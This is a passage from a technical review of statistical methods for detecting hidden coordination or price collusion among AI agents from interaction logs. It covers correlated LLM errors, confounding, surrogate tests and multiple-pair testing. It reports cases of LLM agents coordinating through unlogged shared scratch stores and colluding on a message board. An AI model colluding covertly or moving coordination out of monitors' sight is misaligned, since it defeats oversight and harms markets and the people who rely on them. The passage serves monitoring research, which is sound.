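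Most other measurements concern mistakes, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, their answers matched 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random choices among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between accurate models that shared neither. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong.

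Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy in a different way. Their measure, called CAPA, compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time on four-option questions would give the same answer about 81 percent of the time. If they agree 90 percent of the time, their similarity score, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.46. Two models that are each right half the time would agree by chance on only 33 percent of questions, so the same 90 percent agreement gives a score of 0.85. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.) Goel and colleagues sorted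 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. The scores rose with accuracy, which means that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Sellers built on different models can still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading LLM judges from different providers, about the same as between Gemini judges. Only pairs that combined a leading judge with an open-weight one were nearly independent, at 0.07. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing open-weight models from different families lowered the correlation only from 0.36 to 0.26.

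Some of the highest figures need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But a surprising outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction, so errors can correlate even if the forecasts are independent. This effect also applies to people, so the comparison with them is more informative than the 0.77 alone.

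### Choosing the right baseline

These measurements matter to a monitor because independence is the wrong null hypothesis for agents that resemble each other. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula to show how correlation adds to chance overlap. If two events have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, both occur with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

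An earlier example raised an alarm when two sellers made the same move in at least 15 of 20 rounds. Independent sellers that raise their prices half the time would trigger it in about 2 percent of logs. Suppose instead that the moves of two unconnected sellers have a correlation of 0.42, as the judges' errors did. They would match in 71 percent of rounds and trigger the alarm in about 46 percent of their logs. To keep false positives at or below 2 percent, the monitor would have to require at least 19 matches. The chance of catching a pair that matches in 90 percent of rounds would then fall from 99 percent to 39 percent.

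Error correlations may not carry over to price moves, so the monitor needs a baseline from the same kind of decision. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a useful model. For each pair among 38 LLMs, they estimate the expected agreement partly from the other 36:

$$\text{expected agreement} = \frac{p_i p_j}{p_i + p_j - p_i p_j} \times \bar{h}$$

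Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two models' error rates. If their errors are independent, the fraction is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is. The other factor, $\bar{h}$, is how often two of the remaining models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong on a question. It accounts for questions where almost every model gives the same wrong answer. If both error rates are 20 percent and $\bar{h}$ is one half, the expected agreement is 0.11 × 0.5, or about 6 percent.

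A monitor could do the same with sellers in other markets that read the same announcement. If most of them raised their prices by ten cents, an identical move by A and B would be unremarkable. However, Tieman and Markou's formula uses error rates averaged over all questions, so a question that is hard for everyone still raises a pair's score. A monitor would do better to estimate the probability of a price rise separately for each announcement.

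Fixing the input may remove almost all of the dependence between answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Across questions, the average errors of two models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. But when the same model answered the same question twice, the variations around its average answer were almost uncorrelated. The answers therefore resembled each other because of the question and the model. A complete log of both sellers' prompts could, in principle, account for most innocent similarity, but a prompt that includes the market's history rarely appears twice, so the monitor has few repeated examples from which to learn each seller's usual response.

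### Similarity or influence?

Sociologists face a harder version of this problem. Friends often behave alike, which could be contagion (one influences the other) or homophily (similar people become friends). Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observation generally cannot separate the two. In their example, Joey jumps off a bridge and so does his friend Ian. Ian might be copying Joey, or they might have become friends because both enjoy taking risks.

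The two main conditions for this result are that hidden traits affect who forms a tie with whom, and that the same traits affect behaviour over time. Because Ian and Joey are friends, Joey's past behaviour is a clue not only to Joey's traits but also to Ian's, which affect what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore helps to predict Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on Ian. Controlling for Ian's past behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because it is only a partial guide to Ian's traits. Assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear doesn't solve it either.

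The same could happen on a platform where agents choose whom to message. Cautious agents might prefer to message other cautious agents and later adopt the same pricing tactic, so the tactic would appear to spread through their messages. This risk arises mainly when the monitor pools many pairs of agents. In a log of only two sellers, a fixed trait cannot by itself make prices move together from round to round, but it can make both sellers respond alike to changing news. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings, such as this news, as a separate problem from homophily.

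A stronger link from A to B than from B to A does not prove influence, because a shared trait can also produce a difference between the two directions. The argument for relying on direction is that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument by simulating networks of 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence. Each person named one friend, preferring people whose trait was close to average. In about 77 percent of 5,000 simulations, the difference between the two directions had the sign that influence would produce.

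Contagion is identifiable if the recorded information captures everything about the hidden traits that affects behaviour, or everything about them that affects ties. The second condition is often easier to meet for AI agents than for people. If a platform assigns partners at random, or by a rule that uses only logged information, hidden traits have no effect on who meets whom beyond what the log already records. The first condition is harder to meet, because a model's name in the log identifies a set of habits without describing them.

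### Conditioning and its cost

Conditioning on every shared input, the obvious remedy, makes real links harder to detect. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from climate science, where Pacific sea temperatures affect air temperatures in British Columbia. With 468 months of data, a test that also conditioned on one unrelated series would detect the link 85 percent of the time. Replacing that series with one driven by the Pacific temperatures lowered the detection rate to 53 percent, because the new series already contained some of the same information. Adding six irrelevant series reduced it further, to 40 percent.

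Conditioning can also add synergy, as in the XOR example, so *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) criticises the belief that each added series makes the analysis sharper.

Runge and colleagues designed a method called PCMCI to condition on fewer series. To find what affects B's price, the first stage starts with the past values of every series in the log. It removes values with no association with B's price, then those whose association disappears after conditioning on the strongest remaining candidate, then on the two strongest, and so on. This usually leaves a short list. The second stage tests each possible link, such as the one from A's price two rounds ago to B's price now, while conditioning on the lists for both prices. Including A's list helps prevent false alarms when each series depends strongly on its own past.

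*Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) introduced PCMCI+, which also looks for links within a single round. In simulations with strongly autocorrelated series, PCMCI+ controlled false positives better and found more of the true links than the older PC algorithm it builds on. In October 2026, Runge corrected the rule for ending the first stage. The correction does not change the simulation results or the proof that the method finds the right links given unlimited data.

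That proof assumes that the log contains every common driver, that it has no measurement error, that the process is stationary, and that researchers have not selected the data based on the variables. Unlogged news violates the first assumption, and even a 1 percent error in the news violates the second. The proof also requires real links to show up as associations in the tests. If Seller C follows the XOR rule, its move has no association with either A's or B's move alone, so the first stage would discard both real causes.

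Lee and Park used PCMCI+ in their two-seller games to guard against remaining confounding within a round. It agreed with the Granger tests for most pairs of variables, which they took as evidence that the links did not depend on one method. But both methods assume no hidden common driver, so both can make the same mistake. Their simulation was fully logged, which gave better protection against this mistake. *Causality for Earth Science* (2024) describes another variant, LPCMCI, for data with hidden common drivers. But even LPCMCI could not tell whether B copies A or reads the same unlogged news later than A if both cases produce identical logs.

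### Closing the channel

Researchers can run the same market twice, once with the suspected channel open and once with it closed, rather than try to record every shared input. Both runs should use the same models, prompts, news and schedule. If A and B are just as strongly linked when the channel is closed, the channel is not needed to explain the link. Nakamura and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without a secret channel follows this logic.

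The agents used to measure baseline agreement also need the same incentives as the agents under investigation. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded LLMs for giving the same answer as another copy, agreement rose from 58 to 72 percent, even though the copies had no contact. Asked simply to name a positive number, the models chose 1 about 6 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent when they were rewarded for matching. A baseline from agents with no reason to coordinate would therefore be too low. Game theory's usual baseline can be too low for the same reason. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes a game in which two agents choose the same option without communicating and earn 3 and 2 points, whereas agents that randomised according to the standard equilibrium would average 1.2 each.

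A monitor cannot easily be sure that a channel is closed. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents working on interdependent tasks shared only a scratch store for temporary files, and no one told them that other agents existed. GPT-6 Astra's agents still found and used each other's work in all 50 runs. If both the open and the closed market had such a store, the two runs might look equally coordinated, and the monitor would wrongly conclude that the agents were not communicating.

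Small changes to the prompt can matter just as much. When the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, agents running the same model accessed each other's work in only 1 run out of 50. They still inspected the store once at the start, but did not look again after their partner had written to it. A closed run with slightly different instructions could therefore look less coordinated because of the instructions rather than the closed channel. Closing a channel also removes any legitimate information it carried, and sellers without that information may set different prices even if they never colluded. The comparison also cannot detect tacit collusion through public prices if those prices remain visible in both runs.

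### Agents that never met

A negative control is a comparison in which influence is impossible, so any apparent influence must have another cause. Shalizi and Thomas describe a version from an earlier study of social networks. To test whether Joey influences Ian, it adds a third person who is as similar to Ian as Joey is but has no influence on him. The third person's apparent influence shows how much similarity alone can produce, and any apparent influence from Joey beyond that amount is presumably real.

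For the sellers, the control could be Seller C, which uses the same model and reads the same news as A but operates in a separate market. In the example with late news, the transfer entropy from C to B is 1 bit, the same as from A to B, so the monitor has no reason to suspect A. Neuroscientists need similar controls when two people watch the same film and their brain signals move together.

The control fails if C receives the news at a different time from A. If C's feed is as slow as B's, C's past contains only news that B has already acted on, and the transfer entropy from C to B is zero. A's score would then exceed the control by a full bit even though A has no influence on B. C also has to be separate from A, since a seller that reads A's public posts could carry A's influence into the control.

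Monitors could instead make artificial pairs by matching A's prices from one run with B's from another. Agents in different runs can't influence each other, but they also read different news. The artificial pairs would therefore lack the link that shared news creates, and that link would look like influence in the real pair. Monitors could avoid this by using the same sequence of news in both runs, which is possible in a simulation but not in a live market.

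### Links that conditioning creates

Conditioning on something that two agents both affect can create a statistical link between them, often through the choice of which data to examine. Suppose sellers A and B each raise their price in a random half of rounds, independently of each other. Customers complain whenever at least one price rises, and an investigator examines only the rounds with complaints. In those rounds, it is equally likely that only A, only B, or both raised their price. If A held its price, B must have raised its own. The selected data therefore contain 0.25 bits of mutual information per round, although the complete log contains none.

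Tieman and Markou examine only cases in which at least one model is wrong, and their formula corrects for this selection. If two independent models each make mistakes on 20 percent of questions, each is wrong on 56 percent of the selected questions. Multiplying those rates gives an expected 31 percent on which both are wrong, but the true figure is 11 percent. Without the correction, the models would seem to avoid each other's mistakes.

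Conditioning only on events that happened before either seller acted can still create a misleading association, as in Shalizi and Thomas's network. A friendship exists before the behaviour in question, but both people's hidden traits affected whether it formed. Looking only at friends therefore links their traits, just as looking only at complaints links the sellers' moves. An investigator who examines only pairs of agents that chose to message each other makes the same kind of selection.

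Shalizi and Thomas suggest a test that ignores the ties between people. A researcher would divide everyone into two groups at random, test whether one group's past helps predict the other group's future, and average the results over many random divisions. Under their assumptions, the first group's past improves the prediction only if there is influence. They warn that the test may have very little power, because most of the people it compares have no connection. It would also fail in a market with shared news, since a group with faster feeds would help predict a group with slower ones.

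## Autocorrelation, short logs and many pairs of agents

Two sellers that share no news, model or instructions can still appear linked. Prices usually change slowly, so each price is close to the ones just before it, and two sellers' prices can drift in the same direction for many rounds by chance. Ordinary significance tests treat each round as independent evidence, so they underestimate how often this happens. Short logs and large groups of agents also produce false alarms.

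### Nonsense correlation

Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England fell almost in step with the death rate. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, calculated a correlation of 0.95 between the two. By the usual test, the odds against a correlation that high arising by chance were many millions to one. But the test assumes that each year's figure is independent of the previous year's, which was far from true of either series.

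Yule then calculated hundreds of correlations between unrelated series of ten numbers. With purely random numbers, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as theory predicts. With running totals of random numbers, the standard deviation rose to between 0.50 and 0.60 in three sets of trials. With still smoother series, in which successive changes were also related, about 58 percent of the correlations were above 0.8 or below −0.8.

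A random walk is a running total of random steps. A price that moves slightly up or down from its last value each round behaves much like one. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, regressed one random walk of 50 steps on another, unrelated one. In 100 trials, a test at the 5 percent significance level indicated a relationship about three-quarters of the time. With five unrelated walks as predictors, the figure was 96 percent. A longer log may not help. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that for some independent series of this kind, the correlation does not seem to settle on one value as the data accumulate.

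When Granger and Newbold used the changes from step to step instead of the levels, the false-positive rate for random walks fell to between 2 and 10 percent. They recommended this for highly autocorrelated series, though not as a solution for every case. It creates a particular problem in the two-seller market, where a price that stays at the monopoly level looks the same as one that stays at the competitive level, because both have changes of zero.

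### How much evidence 300 rounds contain

Many series have a shorter memory than a random walk. Suppose the prices of Sellers A and B are unrelated, but each has an autocorrelation of 0.9 from one round to the next, and this fades geometrically over longer gaps. Granger and Newbold quote a formula for how much the measured correlation $r$ then varies by chance over $T$ rounds:

$$\text{var}(r) = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\phi_A\phi_B}{1-\phi_A\phi_B}$$

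Here $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the two autocorrelations. With both at 0.9, the second fraction is 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5. The 300 rounds therefore have an *effective sample size* of about 32, meaning they contain as much evidence as about 32 independent rounds. A 5 percent test designed for 300 independent rounds raises an alarm when the correlation exceeds about 0.11 in either direction. The standard deviation of the correlation for these sellers is 0.18, so the test gives a false alarm in about half of all logs. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5 percent requires a threshold of about 0.35.

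If only one of the series has a memory, the product $\phi_A\phi_B$ is zero and all 300 rounds count. A Granger regression can therefore fix the problem by including B's own past, so that A's past is used to explain only what B's past leaves unexplained. If the chosen lags capture all of B's memory, the remainder is pure noise, and the memory in A's price doesn't matter. But if B responds to its average price over the last ten rounds and the regression includes only the last two, some memory stays in the errors. If their autocorrelation is 0.5 and that of A's price is 0.9, the same formula gives about 114 effective rounds instead of 300, and the false-positive rate rises from 5 to about 23 percent.

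Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, measured the problem on 1,000 pairs of real brain-scan series, each with 800 time points. The two series in a pair came from different people, so any link a test found between them was false. The table shows how often tests at the 5 percent level found a link.

| Measure | Standard test | Standard test after prewhitening | Corrected test |
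|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 42% | over 88% | 4.7% |
| Granger, number of lags fitted to the data | 17% | 90.5% | 5.5% |
| Granger, 100 lags | 66% | 83% | 6.5% |

Prewhitening, or filtering the series beforehand to remove their autocorrelation, made matters much worse here, although textbooks recommend it. The corrected test uses the unfiltered data and replaces the number of time points with the effective sample size.

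Using 100 lags did not solve the problem, because the standard test in this comparison is accurate only when the series is very long relative to the number of coefficients. The F test accounts for the number of coefficients, but it also gave too many false positives in simulations with heavily smoothed series, and became accurate only at about 100,000 time points. The scans had gone through a digital filter that adds autocorrelation, so a typical market log may have less autocorrelation.

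Autocorrelation can also hide real links. If one price tends to alternate between high and low while the other moves smoothly, $\phi_A\phi_B$ is negative and the standard test flags links too rarely. In one such simulation, Cliff and colleagues found that the standard test detected a weak real link 5 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the corrected test.

### Agents that change during the log

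These corrections assume that the series are stationary. Suppose Sellers A and B act independently, and each raises its price in half of the first 150 rounds, while still exploring, and in a tenth of the last 150. B then raises its price 43 percent of the time if A did so in the previous round, and 24 percent of the time if A did not, because A's price rises mostly come early in the log, when B's are also more frequent. Transfer entropy controls for B's own previous move, but that move only partly reveals the stage of the log, so about 0.02 bits remain. Over 300 rounds, that is enough for a test at the 5 percent level to give a false positive more than half the time.

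Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested for transfer entropy between pairs of agents that could not have influenced each other because they came from separate runs. The agents were simple learning programs trained for 12,000 rounds in two games, a social dilemma and a coordination race. They began by choosing at random and did so less often as they learned. The test flagged all 2,000 pairs in the first game and 1,999 of 2,000 in the second.

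The false-positive rate in the first game stayed at 100 percent even when each agent had its own pace of change. When the amount of random exploration stayed constant, 23.5 percent of pairs still gave false positives, because learning itself changes behaviour. A cutoff on link size high enough to remove all the false links would also have discarded 22 percent of the real links in a comparison group.

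Discarding the first 8,000 rounds lowered the rate to 3.05 percent in the social dilemma but only to 11.8 percent in the coordination race, where many agents had still not settled. LLM sellers don't usually follow a schedule of random exploration, but their behavior can still change when an owner edits the prompt, a provider replaces the model, or an agent's stored memory grows. If the log records when these changes happened, the monitor can test the periods between them separately, though each period will be shorter than the full log.

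### Timing and turn order

The order in which a log lists events can make one agent appear to influence another when it doesn't. Suppose both sellers copy the supplier's coin in the same round, and the software always writes A's move on the line above B's. An analyst who treats the log as one long sequence and measures how well each entry predicts the next will find 1 bit from A to B, because B's entry always matches the one above it, and 0 bits from B to A, because A's next entry reflects a new coin toss. A appears to lead only because its move is listed first. Sorting by round and treating moves within a round as simultaneous removes the false direction. If the analyst is unsure whether the order is real, a quick check is to put B's line first and repeat the measurement, since a direction created by the file format will reverse.

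Agents that act at irregular times create a different problem, because the analyst has to divide the log into windows. Suppose two agents work only during the same eight hours of the day, and each independently edits a shared page in half of those hours. Over whole days, their shared schedule alone makes them edit in the same hour three times as often as independent agents with the same number of edits spread around the clock.

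The OpenAI message board provided real data of this kind. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) grouped edits to the same page into time windows, built a network of agents that edited together, and compared it with randomised versions. This first attempt gave a p-value of about 0.0005. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.) The agents' posts leave no doubt that they coordinated, and the test appeared to confirm this. However, the paper then identifies four pitfalls in analysing such logs and demonstrates each on the same data. A monitor with a log of only times and identities would have had to rely on the p-value alone.

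### Short logs inflate information scores

Estimates of entropy from a short log tend to be too low, because some possible outcomes don't appear in the log. For example, two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, which gives an estimated entropy of 0 bits. The other half of the time, the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit.

Estimates of mutual information and transfer entropy are usually biased the other way, upward. When two independent coins are tossed twice each, both land once on heads and once on tails in a quarter of cases. One coin then appears to determine the other perfectly, and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. In all other cases the estimate is 0, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0.

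When two unrelated sellers can each only raise or hold their price, the transfer entropy estimated by counting averages about 0.07 bits after 20 rounds and 0.005 bits after 300. With three possible moves (up, down or unchanged), the 300-round average is about 0.03 bits. A monitor that ranks pairs of agents by raw transfer entropy will therefore tend to put the pairs with the shortest shared history at the top.

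The Miller–Madow correction, which Papadopoulos and Psannis use, adds about $0.72(m-1)/N$ bits to each estimated entropy, where $m$ is the number of different outcomes seen and $N$ is the number of rounds. This removes much of the bias but not the random scatter in the estimates, so a corrected score still needs to be compared with the scores that chance produces.

Running an experiment only a few times creates similar uncertainty. *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) compares the outputs of LLM agents that communicate with those of isolated agents, using a ratio that equals 1 when communication has no effect. In one condition, the ratio was 3.300 with 5 repetitions and about 1.0 with 15. Liu attributes the earlier value to small-sample noise, but the later runs also controlled the agents' personas more carefully, which may explain part of the change.

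### Surrogate data

Surrogate data are altered copies of a log in which the suspected link is broken. To test for influence from A to B, the monitor first calculates the real score, then alters A's series, leaves B's alone and calculates the score again. After doing this $S$ times, it computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the real log}}{S+1}$$

The result depends on how the monitor alters A's series. The second column below shows what might happen to six of A's moves.

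| Method | Moves 1 2 3 4 5 6 become | What it keeps | Null hypothesis | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 4 1 6 3 2 5 | How often A makes each move | A's moves are independent noise, unrelated to B | A has a memory or changes over time |
| Moving whole blocks | 3 4 1 2 5 6 | A's short-term memory | A and B are unrelated beyond the length of a block | Blocks are too short, or A changes over time |
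| Shuffling within blocks | 2 3 1 6 4 5 | A's slow changes | A and B share only slow changes | The real influence is itself slow, or A has a strong short-term memory |
| Circular shift | 3 4 5 6 1 2 | Nearly all of A's memory | The alignment between A and B does not matter | The log is short, or A changes over time |
| Swapping partners | A's moves 1 to 6 from another run | A's memory and its typical path of learning | B's actual partner is no more closely linked to it than a stranger | The two runs had different shared inputs |

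A full shuffle is the simplest method. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes it as testing whether the data could be independent random noise. Rejecting that hypothesis means little for series such as slowly moving prices, which nobody believed were independent noise. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) warns that shuffling such series produces p-values that are too small, and Cliff and colleagues point to earlier work in which Granger tests that used shuffled data had the same inflated false-positive rate as those that used the standard formulas.

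Shuffling a log in blocks keeps some of its memory, as in Riedl's block-shuffled comparison, but the blocks have to be long enough. At an autocorrelation of 0.9, a block of 20 rounds covers most of the memory, but a log of 300 rounds then has only 15 blocks to rearrange. The joins between blocks are another weakness. *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* explains that rearranging the cycles of a repeating series often creates false jumps, and that shifting the pieces up or down to remove the jumps can introduce artificial long-term correlation.

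A circular shift has only one join, where the end of the log meets its start. Physicists use similar shifts when they search for gravitational waves with two detectors. They slide one detector's data against the other's to learn how often noise alone produces a coincidence. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) prove in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that such tests limit false positives even when each series depends on its own past, provided that both are stationary. Their method can also test a single moment. If both sellers jump to a high price in round 150, the monitor can compare that coincidence with every mismatched pair of moments in the log. The guarantee works best near the middle of the log, where there is plenty of data on either side.

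Short logs limit this method too. According to *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), small shifts leave a strongly autocorrelated series almost unchanged. At an autocorrelation of 0.9, a series must be shifted by about 22 rounds to become nearly unrelated to the original. A log of 300 rounds therefore allows only about a dozen nearly independent shifts, too few to set a 5 percent threshold reliably.

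Neither a full shuffle nor a circular shift helps when agents change over time. Both compare A's early moves with B's late ones, which removes the shared trend from the copies but not from the real log. In tests by Papadopoulos and Psannis, circular shifts flagged all 2,000 unconnected pairs in the social dilemma and 1,964 in the coordination race. Shuffling within 32 blocks of training time kept the trend in the copies as well as the real log, and gave false-positive rates of 5.25 and 5.50 percent.

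This is the most promising result for agents that learn, but the false-positive rate rose to 9.8 percent when the social dilemma had four learning agents instead of one. Shuffling within blocks also preserves any real influence that changes as slowly as the trend, so the shuffled copies score highly too. In a game with such an influence built in, this method detected it in 43 percent of pairs, compared with 57.5 percent for a full shuffle after discarding the early rounds.

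Swapping partners preserves each agent's whole learning path. It would probably have exposed the false links in these games, because the unconnected pairs were themselves made by swapping partners. The method requires several comparable runs, which a live market rarely provides. As with any artificial pair, the agents in all the runs must also have received the same news.

### Testing every pair

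A test that works for one pair can still fail for a large group. One hundred agents form 9,900 ordered pairs. If ten of the links are real, a calibrated test at the 5 percent level will falsely flag about 495 of the other 9,890 pairs. With 80 percent power, it will find eight of the real links. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged pairs are then real, even though each result is significant at the 5 percent level.

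Lee and Park's smaller study used 288 Granger tests across 48 games with three sellers, so about 14 arrows would appear by chance if no seller's past predicted another's price. They found far more, but their series were not stationary, so well over 14 of the arrows could be false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 9,900 pairs, a p-value must be below about 0.000005 to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false arrow in the network at or below 5 percent. For a simple two-sided test, a link that the monitor would have detected 80 percent of the time without the correction now has about a 4 percent chance of detection, so the monitor will probably find none of the ten. Restoring the 80 percent detection rate would take a log about 3.7 times as long.

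Correcting for many pairs also takes a lot of computation when the p-values come from surrogates. With 200 surrogate copies per pair, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, so no pair could pass the Bonferroni threshold. Reaching it takes about 198,000 copies per pair, or nearly two billion for the whole group.

False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false arrows among those the monitor draws. The usual method, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a limit of 5 percent, it finds the last position $k$ at which the p-value is no larger than $0.05 \times k/9{,}900$ and accepts every link up to that point. The threshold becomes easier to meet as more small p-values appear. If 1,000 of the 9,900 possible links were real, this method would find about 39 percent of them, compared with 4 percent under Bonferroni.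 With only ten real links, it would do hardly better than Bonferroni. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which is uncertain when every agent appears in 198 of them.

Hidden coordination is probably rare in most groups, so it often makes more sense to reduce the number of tests. If an operator decides before looking at the log that only ten agents have a reason to collude, there are 90 ordered pairs to test, and the power under Bonferroni rises from 4 to about 26 percent. The operator has to choose the agents using information from outside the data, such as who owns them or who profits from high prices. Picking the ten agents whose prices look most alike and testing only those would bring back the false arrows that the correction removes.

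None of these corrections helps if the individual p-values are wrong. A same-round correlation has no direction, so 100 agents make 4,950 pairs. Suppose the agents are all unrelated, every price has an autocorrelation of 0.9, and the monitor treats the 300 rounds as independent. Even with a Bonferroni correction, it would report about 750 false links.

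## What these tests have achieved in neuroscience

Neuroscientists apply Granger tests and transfer entropy to recordings that resemble interaction logs. Both are long, strongly autocorrelated series from many units that influence one another and share inputs. Unlike most people who monitor AI agents, neuroscientists can sometimes check the results. They can use electrodes to locate where a signal starts, and stimulation and anatomy to identify real connections. In simulations, they choose the connections themselves. In studies that made such checks, the tests were often good at detecting that two signals were linked but much worse at identifying which one led.

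### The source of seizures in rats

David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, studied rats bred to have a form of absence epilepsy. Earlier electrode recordings had established that the rats' seizures, which last about 20 seconds, start in a small part of the cortex that processes touch around the mouth. The researchers could therefore test whether brain imaging would identify the same source. They scanned six rats with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood supply rather than the electrical activity of neurons, and implanted electrodes in five others. They then looked for the direction of influence between the cortical source and two deeper regions, the thalamus and the striatum.

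The table shows which region led in each pair. Each number is the Granger strength in the leading direction minus the strength in the opposite direction.

| Pair | Granger test on the raw scans | Granger test after correction | Implanted electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical source and striatum | Striatum (0.047) | Cortical source (0.017) | Cortical source |
| Cortical source and thalamus | Neither (0.000) | Cortical source (0.032) | Cortical source |
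| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum (0.011) | Striatum (0.010) | Neither |

The raw scans pointed to the wrong region because blood flow reacts at different speeds in different parts of the brain. The cortical source became active first, but its blood flow reacted most slowly, so in the scans it seemed to follow. Its blood response was about 21 seconds wide, compared with 7 to 9 seconds in the other two regions. To correct for these differences, David and colleagues estimated each region's blood response and worked backwards from the scans to the underlying activity. According to *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, they could assess the regional differences because they had also measured electrical activity.

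A logging delay can reverse the apparent direction of influence in the same way. Suppose Seller A flips a fair coin each round to decide whether to raise its price, and Seller B copies A one round later, but the software records A's moves two rounds late. Each of B's moves then appears in the log one round before the move it copied. The transfer entropy computed from this log is 1 bit from B to A and zero from A to B, when the true values are the reverse.

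Even the corrected analysis was not completely right, because it still had the striatum leading the thalamus, which the electrodes did not confirm. The p-value for that arrow was 0.046, close to the 0.038 for the correct arrow from the cortical source to the striatum, so the statistics did not distinguish the two. The results also varied between rats and became clear only when the researchers combined them. The 2011 review *Effective connectivity* called this study the only experimental examination of these issues up to that time.

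Simulated scans gave similar reason for caution. FMRIB's *NetSim*, which Smith and colleagues at an Oxford imaging centre published in 2011, generated realistic fMRI data from many known networks and compared methods for recovering the connections. Methods based on correlation were often quite successful, but methods based on time lags, which include Granger tests, performed "very poorly". *Effective connectivity* describes the evidence from simulations as mixed, since several other papers supported Granger tests for fMRI, and one found they had an advantage with long series.

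### Rebuilding networks of neurons

Calcium imaging makes neurons glow when they fire, so researchers can film more than a thousand at once. But each frame lasts tens of milliseconds, about ten times too long to follow the firing. In *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals*, Stetter, Battaglia and colleagues (2012) tested whether transfer entropy could still recover the connections between neurons from such slow recordings. They simulated networks with known wiring, turned an hour of activity into artificial films, and added the blur that scattered light causes in real ones.

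Ordinary transfer entropy did worse than guessing, largely because one neuron's firing and its effect on another often fall within the same frame. Stetter and colleagues therefore let the source's activity in the current frame count as a possible cause, and used only the periods when the network as a whole was fairly quiet. During the synchronised bursts between those periods, when almost all neurons fire together, the method did no better than chance.

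With both changes, the method found 40 to 80 percent of the real links at a threshold where it also reported 10 percent of the absent links as real. This is well above chance, but if one possible link in ten is real, finding 60 percent of them still means reporting three false links for every two real ones. With a stricter threshold that kept only the top tenth of scores, about 600 of the reported links in one network were real and 400 were false.

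The method mostly failed to recover direction. In one of the simulated networks, only 4 percent of the one-way links were among the top tenth of scores, less than the 10 percent expected by chance. When the method did find a one-way link, it added a false link in the opposite direction 85 percent of the time. Letting events in the same frame count as causes made links easier to detect, but a frame does not record which event came first. Mutual information, which has no direction, sometimes did better than transfer entropy at estimating how tightly clustered a network was.

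Stetter and colleagues also applied the method to an hour-long recording of real neurons grown in a dish. The network they reconstructed was more clustered than randomly rewired versions of it, but nobody knew the true connections, so this result shows only that the method can be used on real data. A follow-up paper, *Transfer Entropy Reconstruction and Labeling of Neuronal Connections from Simulated Calcium Imaging* (Orlandi, Stetter and colleagues, 2014), reports that in simulations the method can reliably recover both excitatory and inhibitory connections, provided that neurons fire often enough between bursts.

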